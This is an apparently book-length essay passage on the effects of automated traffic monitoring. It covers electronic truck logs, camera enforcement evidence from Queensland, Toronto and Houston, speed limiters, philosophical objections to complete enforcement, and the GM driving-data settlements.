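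The electronic log also changes how a driver deals with his dispatcher. When logs were on paper, a driver could say he had used up his legal hours when he was really too tired to go on. Now the dispatcher can see on a screen that he has two hours left and ask why the truck isn't moving. The law requires only a record of hours, but many firms buy the log as part of a larger system that also tracks location, fuel use and hard braking. Some firms post rankings of their drivers where colleagues can see them. Levy found firms that paid bonuses to drivers' wives, hoping the wives would pressure the drivers at home.

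Some truckers in her book leave the job, often experienced drivers who resent having their judgement checked by a machine. Their departure could make a firm's remaining drivers look more compliant even if no individual had changed. Jin and Vasserman had to remove the same selection effect from their figures. Other truckers get round the device, sometimes with help from an employer willing to edit the log to get the load delivered.

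Early electronic logs came in many designs, and a roadside inspector might have to climb up to the cab and work out an unfamiliar screen while the driver watched. Many inspectors preferred to wave through trucks that appeared to have one. Some drivers who still kept paper logs noticed this and put a sticker on the truck falsely announcing an electronic log, which was much easier than keeping to the limits on hours. The trick worked because inspectors had come to treat the device as proof of compliance. Levy's interviews cannot show how many drivers used it.

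## What monitored streets do to behaviour

Street cameras record everyone who passes, so we can use them to test premise 3 on a much wider range of people than insurance customers and truckers. We can also use them to test premise 4 on cities.

### From camera to fine

Suppose a woman drives past a camera in Brisbane with a phone in her hand. The camera photographs her number plate and front seats, as it does for every car. Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras* explains that software then checks the images for a phone or an unfastened seatbelt and excludes those with neither. An outside contractor's staff look at the rest. If they and state officials agree that she was holding a phone, the state looks up the plate in the vehicle register and fines the car's owner, even if the car isn't hers.

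The Queensland Audit Office examined these cameras in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). Seniors Discount Club's *AI image recognition technology used to detect traffic offences raises privacy concerns* gives most of the audit's figures for 2024. The third row comes from WhichCar and apparently refers to the officials' check.

| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of the stage before |
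|---|---|---|
| Software assesses images | 208.4 million | |
| Contractor's staff review | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Second manual review | about 137,000 | 5% |
| Fine | about 114,000 | 83% |

The software flagged about 2.6 million cases that did not end in a fine, or 1.2% of everything it assessed. Some were probably real offences that a blurred image could not prove, so this is an upper limit on false alarms. Still, if Queensland had fined everyone the software flagged, about 23 of every 24 fines would have lacked enough evidence.

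A much lower error rate would still produce many false accusations in a large city. Suppose people cross at monitored lights five million times a day, 1% of those crossings are on red, and software catches them all but also flags one lawful crossing in a thousand. It would make about 50,000 correct accusations a day and 5,000 false ones, or 1.8 million false ones a year. A human check that removed 99% of the mistakes would leave about 18,000 a year. If fines cut illegal crossings to one in a thousand, the number of false accusations would hardly change, but they would make up half of all accusations.

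Face recognition adds another source of error, because the software compares each face with many others. Suppose any two strangers have a one in ten million chance of matching by mistake. If a visitor is not on file and the system compares their face with those of ten million residents, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 63%.

In a well-known error in November 2018, a camera at a crossing in the Chinese city of Ningbo mistook a face in an advertisement on the side of a bus for a pedestrian walking through a red light, as Tang (2018) reported. The face belonged to Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric. The system put her government ID number and her name, with the surname wrong, on a public screen, according to Engadget (2018). The police later deleted the offence and said they had upgraded the system.

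The error came before the face matching, when the software classified a picture of Dong on a bus as a pedestrian. A more accurate face matcher would not have helped, because the face really was Dong's. Anyone who had looked at the image before it went up on the screen would have noticed the mistake.

Human review does not catch mistakes that happen after it. A design fault in Queensland's camera detection system gave drivers double penalty points for some passenger seatbelt offences between November 2021 and August 2023, and a few people wrongly lost their licences, according to GovTech Review's *Fault uncovered in camera detection program* (2023). Auditors found that the transport department had introduced human review but had never fully assessed the system's ethical risks.

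### Speed cameras and the spread of speeds

Researchers have studied speed cameras for longer than any other kind of automated street enforcement. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?*, a 2010 Cochrane review, covers 35 studies. Every study that measured speed found slower traffic, and all 28 that counted crashes found fewer of them near the cameras. The proportion of vehicles speeding fell by 14% to 65% compared with similar roads without cameras. The reviewers rated the studies moderate quality at best, and did not calculate an average effect because the studies differed so much.

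Studies of speed cameras can overstate their effect. Cities tend to install cameras after an unusually high number of crashes, and the number usually falls afterward even without a camera, an effect called regression to the mean. *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps* (Høye, 2014) pooled 15 studies and found that cameras cut crashes by about 20%, with no sign that regression to the mean explained the result. It also found a 51% fall in fatal crashes, which regression to the mean may partly explain.

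Toronto offers better evidence on predictability, because the city has published the distribution of speeds as well as how high they were. It introduced speed cameras in 2020, mostly near schools. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* reports that the cameras reduced the number of speeding vehicles by 45% in a study of 250 zones. The province of Ontario banned speed cameras from 14 November 2025. After the ban, city staff measured speeds again at 104 of the sites and reported the results in the City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation…* (2026).

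| Speed | With cameras | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 79.6% | 56.2% |
| 1–10 km/h over | 18.4% | 35.7% |
| 11–15 km/h over | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 16 km/h or more over | 0.6% | 2.9% |

A guess that every passing car would keep to the limit would have been wrong 20% of the time with the cameras and 44% of the time without them. Entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Song and colleagues applied to phone records, was 0.84 bits for these four bands with the cameras and 1.37 bits without them. The cameras had made drivers more regular as well as slower, which premise 3 requires and the insurance studies mostly don't measure. The staff did not compare these streets with others that never had cameras, but a change this large at 101 of 104 sites is unlikely to be a coincidence. In Ottawa, compliance at six of the first camera sites rose from 16% to 87% over four years, according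 to Global News.

It is too early to say whether the ban has increased deaths. CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026) compares the 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025 with 16 to 21 deaths in the same months of the previous three years. The staff report also includes the winter before those, when the cameras were running and Toronto had 25 fatal collisions as well.

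Toronto used speed cameras to reduce crashes, not to make drivers easier for software to predict. The city had also come to rely on the fines, which paid for school crossing guards. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called the cameras a "cash grab", and his government has promised municipalities $210 million for measures such as speed bumps, which also make traffic more regular but don't record anyone.

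### Certainty, severity and distance

Economic research on deterrence usually starts from a model Gary Becker published in 1968. An offender compares what he would gain with the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught multiplied by the size of the punishment. If a driver cares only about the average cost, a certain $75 fine should deter him as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $75,000 fine.

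The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that people respond much more to the probability of punishment than to its size. A driver who has run fifty red lights without a ticket has learned that the risk of being fined is close to zero, so doubling the fine will not change his mind. If a small fine reliably follows the offence, he learns to expect it. Police and courts also tend to be reluctant to impose very harsh penalties for minor offences.

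Cameras make drivers who run red lights far more likely to get a ticket. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) puts the chance of a ticket for running a red light in front of a camera at close to 100%. In the year after Houston turned its cameras off, the whole city issued 17,282 red-light tickets, barely more than the 17,055 issued at a single junction in the cameras' last year.

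Results from South Australia's phone cameras suggest that even a warning letter can change drivers' behaviour if they are likely to receive one. During testing in 2024, the cameras detected phone use in about 1% of passing vehicles, according to CarExpert. The rate fell to 0.42% in the last 30 days of a three-month warning period. In the first month of fines it was 0.23%, or 10,319 of 4.5 million vehicles, according to South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection cameras making their mark* (2024).

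About three-quarters of the fall came before anybody had to pay a fine. The cameras may have caused less of the fall than it appears, because the police had no comparison group, drivers knew that fines were coming, and the test detections may not have gone through the same checks as the later notices. Some drivers also ignored the fines. Nevett reports that one motorist was caught committing 41 offences in six months.

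Recording people does little to change their behaviour if misconduct has no consequences. 404 Media, criticising Larry Ellison's plan for police body cameras, points out that research has found no consistent effect of such cameras on police conduct, partly because many officers filmed committing brutality faced no severe consequences.

Certainty also explains why drivers slow down for a camera and speed up again once they have passed it, since a fine is almost certain on one short stretch of road and very unlikely on the next. Høye found that the effect on crashes weakens with distance, and *Voronoi-Based Heuristic Algorithms for Speed Camera Location Considering Area-Wide Influence* reports estimates of a camera's reach ranging from a few hundred metres to several kilometres. The College of Policing reports that hidden and visible cameras have shown no difference in effect, although hiding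 cameras should make drivers cautious over a wider area.

Average-speed cameras photograph each car at two points and divide the distance between them by the time taken. A car that covers five kilometres in three minutes has averaged 100 km/h wherever it braked. Drivers therefore gain nothing by braking at the camera, which should make their driving steadier. SWOV's *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?* reports that these systems reduce crashes by 30%, compared with 19% for ordinary cameras.

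Drivers mostly return to their old habits when monitoring stops. The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023) found that part of the reduction in speed at 39 sites remained 28 to 45 days after the city moved the mobile cameras elsewhere. In a study that Gallagher and Fisher cite, a year after the cameras were removed, drivers were running red lights as often as they had before the cameras were installed. The insurance customers Jin and Vasserman studied also went back to their old driving habits once the monitoring device was out of the car.

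### When one kind of crash replaces another

A driver close to a junction when the light turns yellow may be unable either to stop safely or to get through before it turns red. Traffic engineers call this stretch the dilemma zone. When a camera can get drivers fined for running the red light, more of them brake, including some who would have been safer to continue. Fewer cars then hit others from the side, but more run into the back of the car in front.

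Houston allowed Gallagher and Fisher to measure both effects. The city had cameras at 66 junctions when its voters narrowly banned them in November 2010. Because a vote removed them all at once, the comparison is much less exposed to regression to the mean than a study of where and when a city chose to install them. Using twelve years of police records, Gallagher and Fisher compared these junctions with similar ones that had never had cameras. After the ban, side-on ("angle") crashes rose by 26% and all other crashes fell by 18%. Angle crashes make up about a third of the total, so the two changes roughly cancel out:

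(1/3 × 26%) − (2/3 × 18%) ≈ −3%

Their estimate for all crashes was also a 3% fall, too small to distinguish from no change, and they found no rise in injuries either.

Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein, in *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, estimated that a single camera at a Houston junction cut collisions by almost 30%, though their estimate relied on the installation of the cameras. Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020), in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, reviewed 38 studies and found that right-angle crashes fell by 24% and crashes with injuries by 20%, while rear-end crashes rose by 19%. Only five of the studies had a low risk of bias, and the better-controlled ones found no statistically significant fall in right-angle crashes.

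There is stronger evidence that red-light cameras replace one type of crash with another than that they improve safety overall. This also complicates premise 3, because the cameras make drivers more likely to obey the signal, which helps the city predict what they will do, but also more likely to brake suddenly, which makes them less predictable to the drivers behind.

Gallagher would rather redesign dangerous junctions, for instance as roundabouts, according to the American Economic Association's *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (2020). Houston collected about $44 million in fines before its voters ended its red-light camera programme, and Texas banned the cameras in 2019. Cities have the means and a motive to monitor drivers, as premise 4 claims, but voters and higher levels of government can take away the means.

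### Screens, blacklists and scores in China

In China, different authorities run several separate practices. Many people outside the country mistakenly believe that these are one system, in which the government gives every citizen a single score that rises and falls with their daily conduct.

Crossing cameras like Ningbo's belong to local police. Many cities began installing them in 2017 and showed jaywalkers' photographs on large screens, according to Li's *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*. Police in Jinan said that year that jaywalking at one busy junction had dropped from 200 cases a day to 20. That would be a large effect, but the figure comes from the police themselves and covers a single junction.

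Since 2013 China's Supreme People's Court has published a national blacklist of debtors who, in the courts' view, could obey a judgment against them but refuse to. They cannot buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains until they settle. The sanction is severe, but it depends only on the recorded failure to obey a judgment, and a debtor cannot get off the list by following the rules for crossing the road.

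Police cameras and the blacklist can work together. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* describes Lao Duan, who was blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras at a major intersection recognised him, and a billboard displayed his face, name and ID number with a message that he was untrustworthy. Duan's case required only a list of debtors and a way to match faces to it, though the essay treats such displays as part of an integrated system of social control across China.

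China's city pilots come closest to the popular idea of social credit. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started its residents on 1,000 points and adjusted their scores for things like volunteering and traffic offences. Other cities designed their own schemes, so scores were not comparable between cities. In 2019 the national planning agency said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them, and in 2020 the central government required a legal basis for credit penalties.

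In 2026 China still has no national score for individuals. A central policy document from March 2025 keeps the blacklists, and rules in force since June 2025 allow face-recognition equipment in public places only where public security requires it and a clear sign is posted. Police can still argue that public security requires a camera at a crossing. The Chinese schemes support the claim that a state will attach sanctions to recorded conduct, but they aim to make people obey rules and repay debts, and a system can shame jaywalkers without predicting what they will do.

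### Sensing for other purposes

Speed, red-light and phone cameras fit the argument fairly well because a recorded offence leads to a penalty. Many other street sensors, such as plate readers, don't work this way. Plate readers check passing cars against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Flock Safety, which runs the best-known network in the United States, normally keeps the records for 30 days so that police can search them after a crime. A driver who speeds past one of these cameras usually hears nothing about it, so she has no new reason to slow down.

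404 Media lists Flock among the companies that have sold their technology as a deterrent. In 2011, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and her colleagues reported that sending patrols with plate readers to randomly chosen crime hot spots in two Virginia jurisdictions had not detectably reduced crime. Those patrols made short visits, so a permanent network of plate readers might still discourage car thieves.

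Thousands of American communities still use Flock's cameras in 2026, but some have stopped using them. Austin and Evanston ended their programmes in 2025 amid worries that the records would help immigration enforcement. Mountain View, in California, switched its cameras off in February 2026 after finding that outside agencies had searched its data without permission.

Sensors that time traffic lights adapt the street to the people using it, which is the reverse of what Gigerenzer predicts. At a British Puffin crossing, sensors detect anyone still in the road and keep the traffic stopped until they have crossed, so an elderly man who walks slowly and stops halfway does not have to walk more predictably.

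Sidewalk Toronto would have combined this kind of sensing with charges for recorded behaviour. In 2017 a public agency chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a new district on 12 acres of the city's waterfront. The company's 2019 plan included traffic signals that would give slower pedestrians more time to cross, and waste chutes that would charge people by how much they threw away. Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's former privacy commissioner, resigned as an adviser in 2018 because other firms would not have had to remove people's identities from the data they collected in the district.

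Sidewalk Labs had also hoped to extend its plans to a much larger area, but the agency held it to the original 12 acres. The company abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty. Nobody built the district, so it provides no evidence of how its sensors would have affected residents. Toronto's own speed cameras, which had a much narrower purpose, lasted almost six years.

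## Rule-following and judgement: what complete enforcement removes

Speed cameras slow drivers down, but they record the same speed whether a driver cares about the children on the pavement or only about the fine. This difference in motive matters to premise 5, which lists the loss of judgement among the drawbacks of monitoring.

A street outside a school might have a limit of 30 km/h. A pedestrian or cyclist hit at that speed is five times as likely to survive as one hit at 50 km/h, according to *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026), a briefing from the road-safety organisation ETSC. A driver who keeps to 30 because she doesn't want to kill a child is following the rule for the reason it exists. She will also slow to 15 when children crowd the kerb, although 30 would still be legal. A driver who keeps to 30 to avoid a penalty from a speed camera may well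 speed up once he has passed it. If a limiter holds his car to 30, he cannot break the rule, whatever he thinks of it.

An insurer's score also penalises speeding, but along the whole road, so the driver has to keep to 30 beyond the camera too. Under the camera or the score, drivers can still act on the better reason, concern for the children, and many care about both the children and the money. The limiter takes away the decision whether to exceed 30, but the driver still has to judge whether 30 is too fast today.

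### Limiters with and without an off switch

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The system reads speed signs with a camera or looks up the limit on a digital map.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that drivers be able to switch off the speed assistance system, which comes back on each time the car starts. They must also be able to exceed the speed it recommends while it is on. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) lets manufacturers choose between a warning and a function that tries to hold the car to the limit. It also forbids the system to keep or transmit records of speeding beyond what it needs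 to work. European drivers therefore get a reminder that carries no penalty.

Several American states have gone much further, but only for drivers with a record of dangerous speeding. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in Arlington in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another.

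Virginia passed its speed limiter law in 2025, and since 1 July 2026 its judges have been able to order the device for drivers convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding (Boleman, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*, 2026). They must order it for reckless drivers who went over 100 mph (Insurance Journal, 2025). Anyone who tampers with the device risks up to 12 months in jail (WTOP, *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting devices*, 2025).

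The law's sponsor, Patrick Hope, told Governing that he sees limiters as an alternative to jail or a suspended licence, because most Americans need to drive to work and to the shops. Some research suggests that three-quarters of people with suspended licences drive anyway. A limiter leaves a driver freer than either of those penalties and probably protects everyone else better.

Washington state also passed a limiter law in 2025, and six more states followed in 2026: Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland and New York. The list comes from *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026) by Families for Safe Streets, which campaigned for these laws. New York's is the only one that relies on camera tickets. New York City can require a limiter in any car that collects 16 school-zone speeding tickets in 12 months, and owners who refuse can lose their registration, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). The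 device must stay in the car for at least a year, according to Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”*. The campaigners expect the law to cover about 10,000 drivers a year.

### The rule and the emergency

Aristotle observed that laws have to be written in general terms, and that some cases will arise that the lawmaker would have treated differently. Suppose a driver is overtaking a tractor on a country road when a car comes round the bend towards her. A few seconds above the limit would get her back into her own lane. She can appeal afterwards if a speed camera catches her, but an appeal would come too late if a limiter kept her from speeding up, so any exception has to be built into the limiter beforehand.

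The device may also miss exceptions written into law. The Commission's annex doesn't require speed assistance to allow for weather, time of day, a trailer or the driver's experience. A system that can't do so uses the limit for the most common conditions. On French motorways, the usual limit of 130 km/h drops to 110 in the rain, but a system that meets the minimum standard could still show 130. The annex leaves the driver responsible for knowing the real limit, which works only if she is still paying attention to more than the display.

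The best reply is that engineers can build in exceptions. While New York's bill was under negotiation, lawmakers were discussing how many times a driver should be able to override the limiter in an emergency, according to News 12 New Jersey. A small allowance would let the driver behind the tractor escape the oncoming car without asking permission, but it would run out quickly if she used it to get to work. Emergencies that call for more speed are also rare, and she can usually brake and drop back. These cases have to be weighed against the 20,017 deaths on EU roads in 2024, which can't be reversed as a wrongful fine can, and many of which happened in crashes where a lower speed would have helped.

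People who enforce rules also have a poor record of making exceptions fairly, whereas a camera applies the same threshold to every car. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson et al., 2020) examined nearly 100 million traffic stops. Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when a driver's race is harder to see, which suggests that some officers were stopping people partly because of their race.

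Automation takes the officer's prejudice out of the individual decision, but people still decide where the cameras go and what the roads around them look like. ProPublica found in 2022 that households in mostly Black and Hispanic parts of Chicago had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Part of the reason was that decades of road building had left wide, fast roads in the Black and Hispanic areas.

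For speed limits, the case for exceptions supports an override and a good appeals process more than it supports letting people speed. It is a much stronger argument against automatically enforcing rules on loitering or disorderly conduct. A man standing outside a shop for an hour may be planning a burglary or waiting for his daughter, and no list of exceptions could cover all the innocent reasons for standing still. If he often waits there, he might have to appeal every week.

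### When a fine replaces a reason

Penalties can also weaken the reasons people already had for behaving well. In the best-known study, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they withdrew it without explanation. The other four centres never had a fine.

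| Late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres that introduced the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Centres without a fine | 10 | 9 | 8 |

*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues) summarises the most familiar explanation, which is that the fine turned the extra care into something parents could buy. A parent who used to feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now feel that she had paid. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which parents' motives do not change. The contract had said nothing about lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually expel a child. When the centre introduced a small fine, they could conclude that nothing worse would happen.

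The two economists repeated the experiment at ten centres and reported similar results in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). This time they followed individual families and found that the families late most often at the start increased their lateness most. They also let the economist Ariel Rubinstein phone the managers to ask about the study.

A French city that fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres had the opposite result, with less lateness after a year. Parents had helped to plan the scheme, and the city explained that the fine was a response to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents therefore had little reason to think they were buying extra time.

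In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a related idea in the laboratory. One person in each pair received 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the other received two points for each one given. Before the choice was made, the recipient could impose a minimum or leave the giver free. When the available minimum was 10 points, givers gave an average of 23 if left free and 17.5 if the minimum was imposed. The minimum ruled out only the lowest amounts, so it should have raised the average, but many people who had been willing to give more apparently took it as a sign of distrust and gave less.

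Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner found a weaker effect in *Hidden costs of control* (2011), which repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. Control again made some people less generous, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine its benefits. When they ran the experiment with 228 people whose pay didn't depend on anyone's choices, the loss outweighed the benefits. People may therefore resent control more when resentment costs them nothing, which is a reason for caution with surveys that ask how they would react to monitoring.

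This objection mostly doesn't apply to traffic fines. A fine for running a red light in Israel was 1,000 shekels at the time, a hundred times the day-care fine, and Gneezy and Rustichini say that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. After the day-care fine ended, parents were still late more than twice as often as before it was introduced. In the red-light study that Gallagher and Fisher cite, drivers only returned to their old rate of violations after camera enforcement ended, so whatever had restrained them before the cameras seems to have remained.

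Small telematics penalties are more worrying. A driver who learns that speeding will cost him a few euros of his discount may decide it is worth the money, as the parents did.

The objection is strongest when a score covers kindness. Rongcheng's scheme gave residents points for volunteering. A man who visits a lonely neighbour for the points may visit just as often as a friend would, but the neighbour would probably mind if she found out, and he has no reason to keep coming once the visits stop earning points. The objection is weaker in traffic, where a pedestrian is just as safe with a driver who slows down only to avoid a fine.

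### Goodness by design

Unlike fines, limiters leave drivers no choice about speeding. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, discusses the question this raises through Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Doctors condition Alex, a violent teenager, so that he can no longer bring himself to hurt anyone. The prison chaplain objects that Alex no longer does wrong but is also no longer capable of moral choice.

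Brownsword thinks the chaplain goes too far in holding that it is better to choose wrong freely than to be conditioned to do right, since people have to be alive before they can lead a moral life. He accepts the weaker claim that doing the right thing for the right reason is better than being conditioned to do it.

Technology can prevent an offence, detect it, or disable the offender afterwards. Brownsword argues that even detection damages moral choice if it is reliable enough, because fear of punishment then crowds out every other consideration. He cites Plato's ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. A person reveals his moral reasons when he knows nobody can catch him, and under complete enforcement he would never be in that position.

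This claim seems too strong. A driver who slows down for children doesn't stop caring about them when the city installs a camera. The camera makes it harder for other people to tell why she slows down, and it may give her own children fewer chances to see someone obey an unenforced rule. These losses are smaller than the loss of moral choice would be.

Brownsword himself gives two good replies to the chaplain. No punishment of Alex can make up for a victim's death, and a repeat offender has already had chances to choose well. Both replies apply to speeding, the second especially to a New York driver with 16 tickets in a year. They don't justify treating littering the same way, because a street cleaner can quickly undo the damage.

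Brownsword also sees a difficulty with the compromise of preventing only the worst crimes. People have the clearest reason to respect one another where the possible harm is greatest, so prevention would take away moral choice in the cases that best teach people why it matters. He acknowledges that he doesn't resolve this problem.

The chaplain's objection isn't very serious for driving. A driver whose car can't speed still decides whether to drink beforehand, look at her phone or let a cyclist go first. She may also have chosen the restriction. Someone who leaves his speed assistance on because he knows he gets impatient has made a moral decision in advance. The objection would have much more force if designers closed off one kind of misconduct after another, particularly if the people living under the rules had no say in them. Brownsword's fictional "West coast" community works like this,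 and its inhabitants can't choose their rules or whether to obey them.

### People who broke the rule first

Some rules deserve to be broken, and a society may learn which ones only after people break them. In a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier imagines AI systems that detect littering, jaywalking or shoplifting and immediately fine the culprit, like "automated speed cameras, but on steroids". He argues that such systems would stop moral progress as well as crime.

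His examples are same-sex relationships and the recreational use of marijuana. Both were at first illegal and considered immoral, then came to be considered moral while still illegal, and finally became legal. In his account, the change depended on a counterculture that could experiment while the law still prohibited it. If every violation had been penalised immediately, few people would have experimented, and the public would have had little chance to change its mind.

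England's history suggests that legislatures would find it harder to reform a law if nobody ever broke it. Parliament partly legalised sex between men in 1967, ten years after a government committee led by John Wolfenden had recommended it. The reform drew partly on the testimony of Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who gave evidence to the committee after going to prison for homosexual offences in 1954.

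Open protest can survive detection but not prevention. Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, and her arrest helped to start the boycott that followed. The certainty of being caught would not have spoiled her protest, but she would have had nothing to refuse if the seat had folded away whenever a white passenger needed it. Brownsword quotes the law professor Lawrence Lessig on rules built into software: "In the well implemented system, there is no civil disobedience." Detection alone is enough to end quiet experiments of the kind Schneier describes.

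A harder objection for Schneier to answer is that weak enforcement has also protected people who did terrible harm. For much of the twentieth century, police in many countries treated a husband's violence against his wife as a private matter, and a system that reported every assault would have helped many women. It is also easy to remember the lawbreakers who turned out to be right and forget the rest. So his argument can't justify weak enforcement of every law, but it makes a better case for weak enforcement where the conduct involves only people who agree to it.

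Somebody still has to decide which conduct qualifies. The governments that punished gay men believed they were preventing harm, and they would probably have put homosexuality high on any list of offences for automatic detection. Whoever draws up such a list is limited to the moral knowledge their society already has.

Speed limits hardly raise this problem. A city that suspects a limit is too low can change the sign on a few roads and count the crashes, without anyone breaking the law first. Houston's voters and Ontario's government removed cameras they disliked through ordinary politics. Schneier's argument is therefore weak against cameras that only enforce speed limits. But a camera that reads number plates outside a school can also read them outside a gay bar, and police enforcing the laws against gay sex in 1954 would have wanted that footage.

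## Privacy: where driving and street data go, and what they reveal

Carmakers' records can also be put to new uses. In the best-documented example, General Motors (GM) sold records of its customers' driving to companies that supply data to insurers.

In 2022 Kenn Dahl, who owned a software company near Seattle, had to pay 21% more for his car insurance. An insurance agent told him that a report from the data broker LexisNexis was part of the reason, so Dahl asked for a copy. The 258-page report, which Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times in March 2024, covered 640 trips that he or his wife had made over six months in a leased Chevrolet Bolt. It listed the times and distance of each trip, and any speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration. LexisNexis had got the trip data from GM.

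### How GM collected and sold the data

Most of what we know about the scheme comes from states that investigated GM, and GM has settled with most of them without admitting wrongdoing. WisBusiness' *DOJ* (2026), a reprinted release from Wisconsin's Department of Justice, gives the states' account of how drivers joined. From 2016 to 2024, GM enrolled millions of people in Smart Driver, a feature of its OnStar connected-car service, and told them it would help them drive more safely. Most signed up at the dealership when they bought the car, through the same process as OnStar. Sales staff often accepted the terms for customers without asking them. The staff's bonuses depended partly on how many people they signed up.

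The Texas Attorney General says buyers were also told that the car's safety features would stop working if they refused. GM's app showed more than 370,000 enrolled drivers as not enrolled. GM later removed these drivers from the programme without telling them, and left their data with the brokers and insurers.

GM's Smart Driver logged hard braking, hard acceleration, sharp cornering, high speeds, seat-belt use, late-night driving and the times of each trip. GM also collected location data. Oregon's complaint alleges that from 2018 GM recorded a car's precise position every three seconds, or 600 points in a half-hour drive (Constantin, 2026, *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*). GM licensed this data to Wejo, a British company that traded connected-car data, and from 2019 the data included an ID linking it to a vehicle.

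Insurers got their data through two other firms, Verisk and LexisNexis. According to Oregon, GM first sold data to Verisk in 2015, while the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) puts the start of sales to both firms in 2020. Both received names, addresses and driving behaviour. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations. LexisNexis received the location of each speeding or hard-braking event and the place where the driver switched off the engine, which showed where people parked. LexisNexis never used these locations in its driver ratings.

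Both firms turned the data into driver reports and ratings, and some insurers raised premiums as a result. Texas also alleges that insurers dropped or refused customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Accuses GM, OnStar of Violating Drivers’ Data Privacy* (2024). California bars insurers from using driving data to set rates, and no insurer ordered reports on Californians.

GM made about $20 million from these sales. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million, so GM made about $2 per driver.

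### Orders, settlements and lawsuits

Schwab reports in *Feds ban GM from selling data for five years after scandal* that GM stopped selling drivers' data after the Times article and ended Smart Driver in April 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, finalised an order against GM on 14 January 2026, but GM paid no fine. The order bars GM for five years from disclosing drivers' locations or behaviour to consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on individuals for insurers and lenders. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to an ambulance crew.

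California did penalise GM. On 8 May 2026, the state announced a $12.75 million settlement, its largest yet under its consumer privacy law (California Attorney General, *When It Comes to Data Privacy*, 2026). GM must also delete most of the driving data it kept, unless customers agree otherwise, and ask the two brokers to delete theirs. The case was the first to enforce the law's data minimisation rule, which limits a company to the data it reasonably needs for its purpose in collecting them.

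On 29 October, 35 other states and the District of Columbia announced a $220 million settlement with GM. It requires GM to get express consent and to supervise how its dealers enrol people. Nguyen (2026), in *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*, quotes Oregon's attorney general as saying that some drivers had paid higher premiums because of the data sales. But The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026) notes that the settlement gives drivers no compensation.

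Drivers who want compensation have to rely on a proposed class action in a federal court in Georgia, where GM argues that its terms allowed the sharing. On 22 April a judge let most of the claims go ahead, including wiretapping claims against GM and credit-reporting claims against the two brokers, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026). The judge has not yet decided the case. Texas sued GM in August 2024 and did not join the October settlement. The law firm Finnegan described the Texas case as still in progress after California had settled.

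The two settlements with states cost GM more than eleven times what it reportedly earned from selling the data. A company that expected to be caught would not have sold it, but GM did so for years before a journalist exposed the practice. When California's privacy regulator asked GM in 2023 what it did with driving and location data, GM did not mention LexisNexis or Verisk. Nagin found that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, and the same is probably true of carmakers.

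### What cars and apps send now

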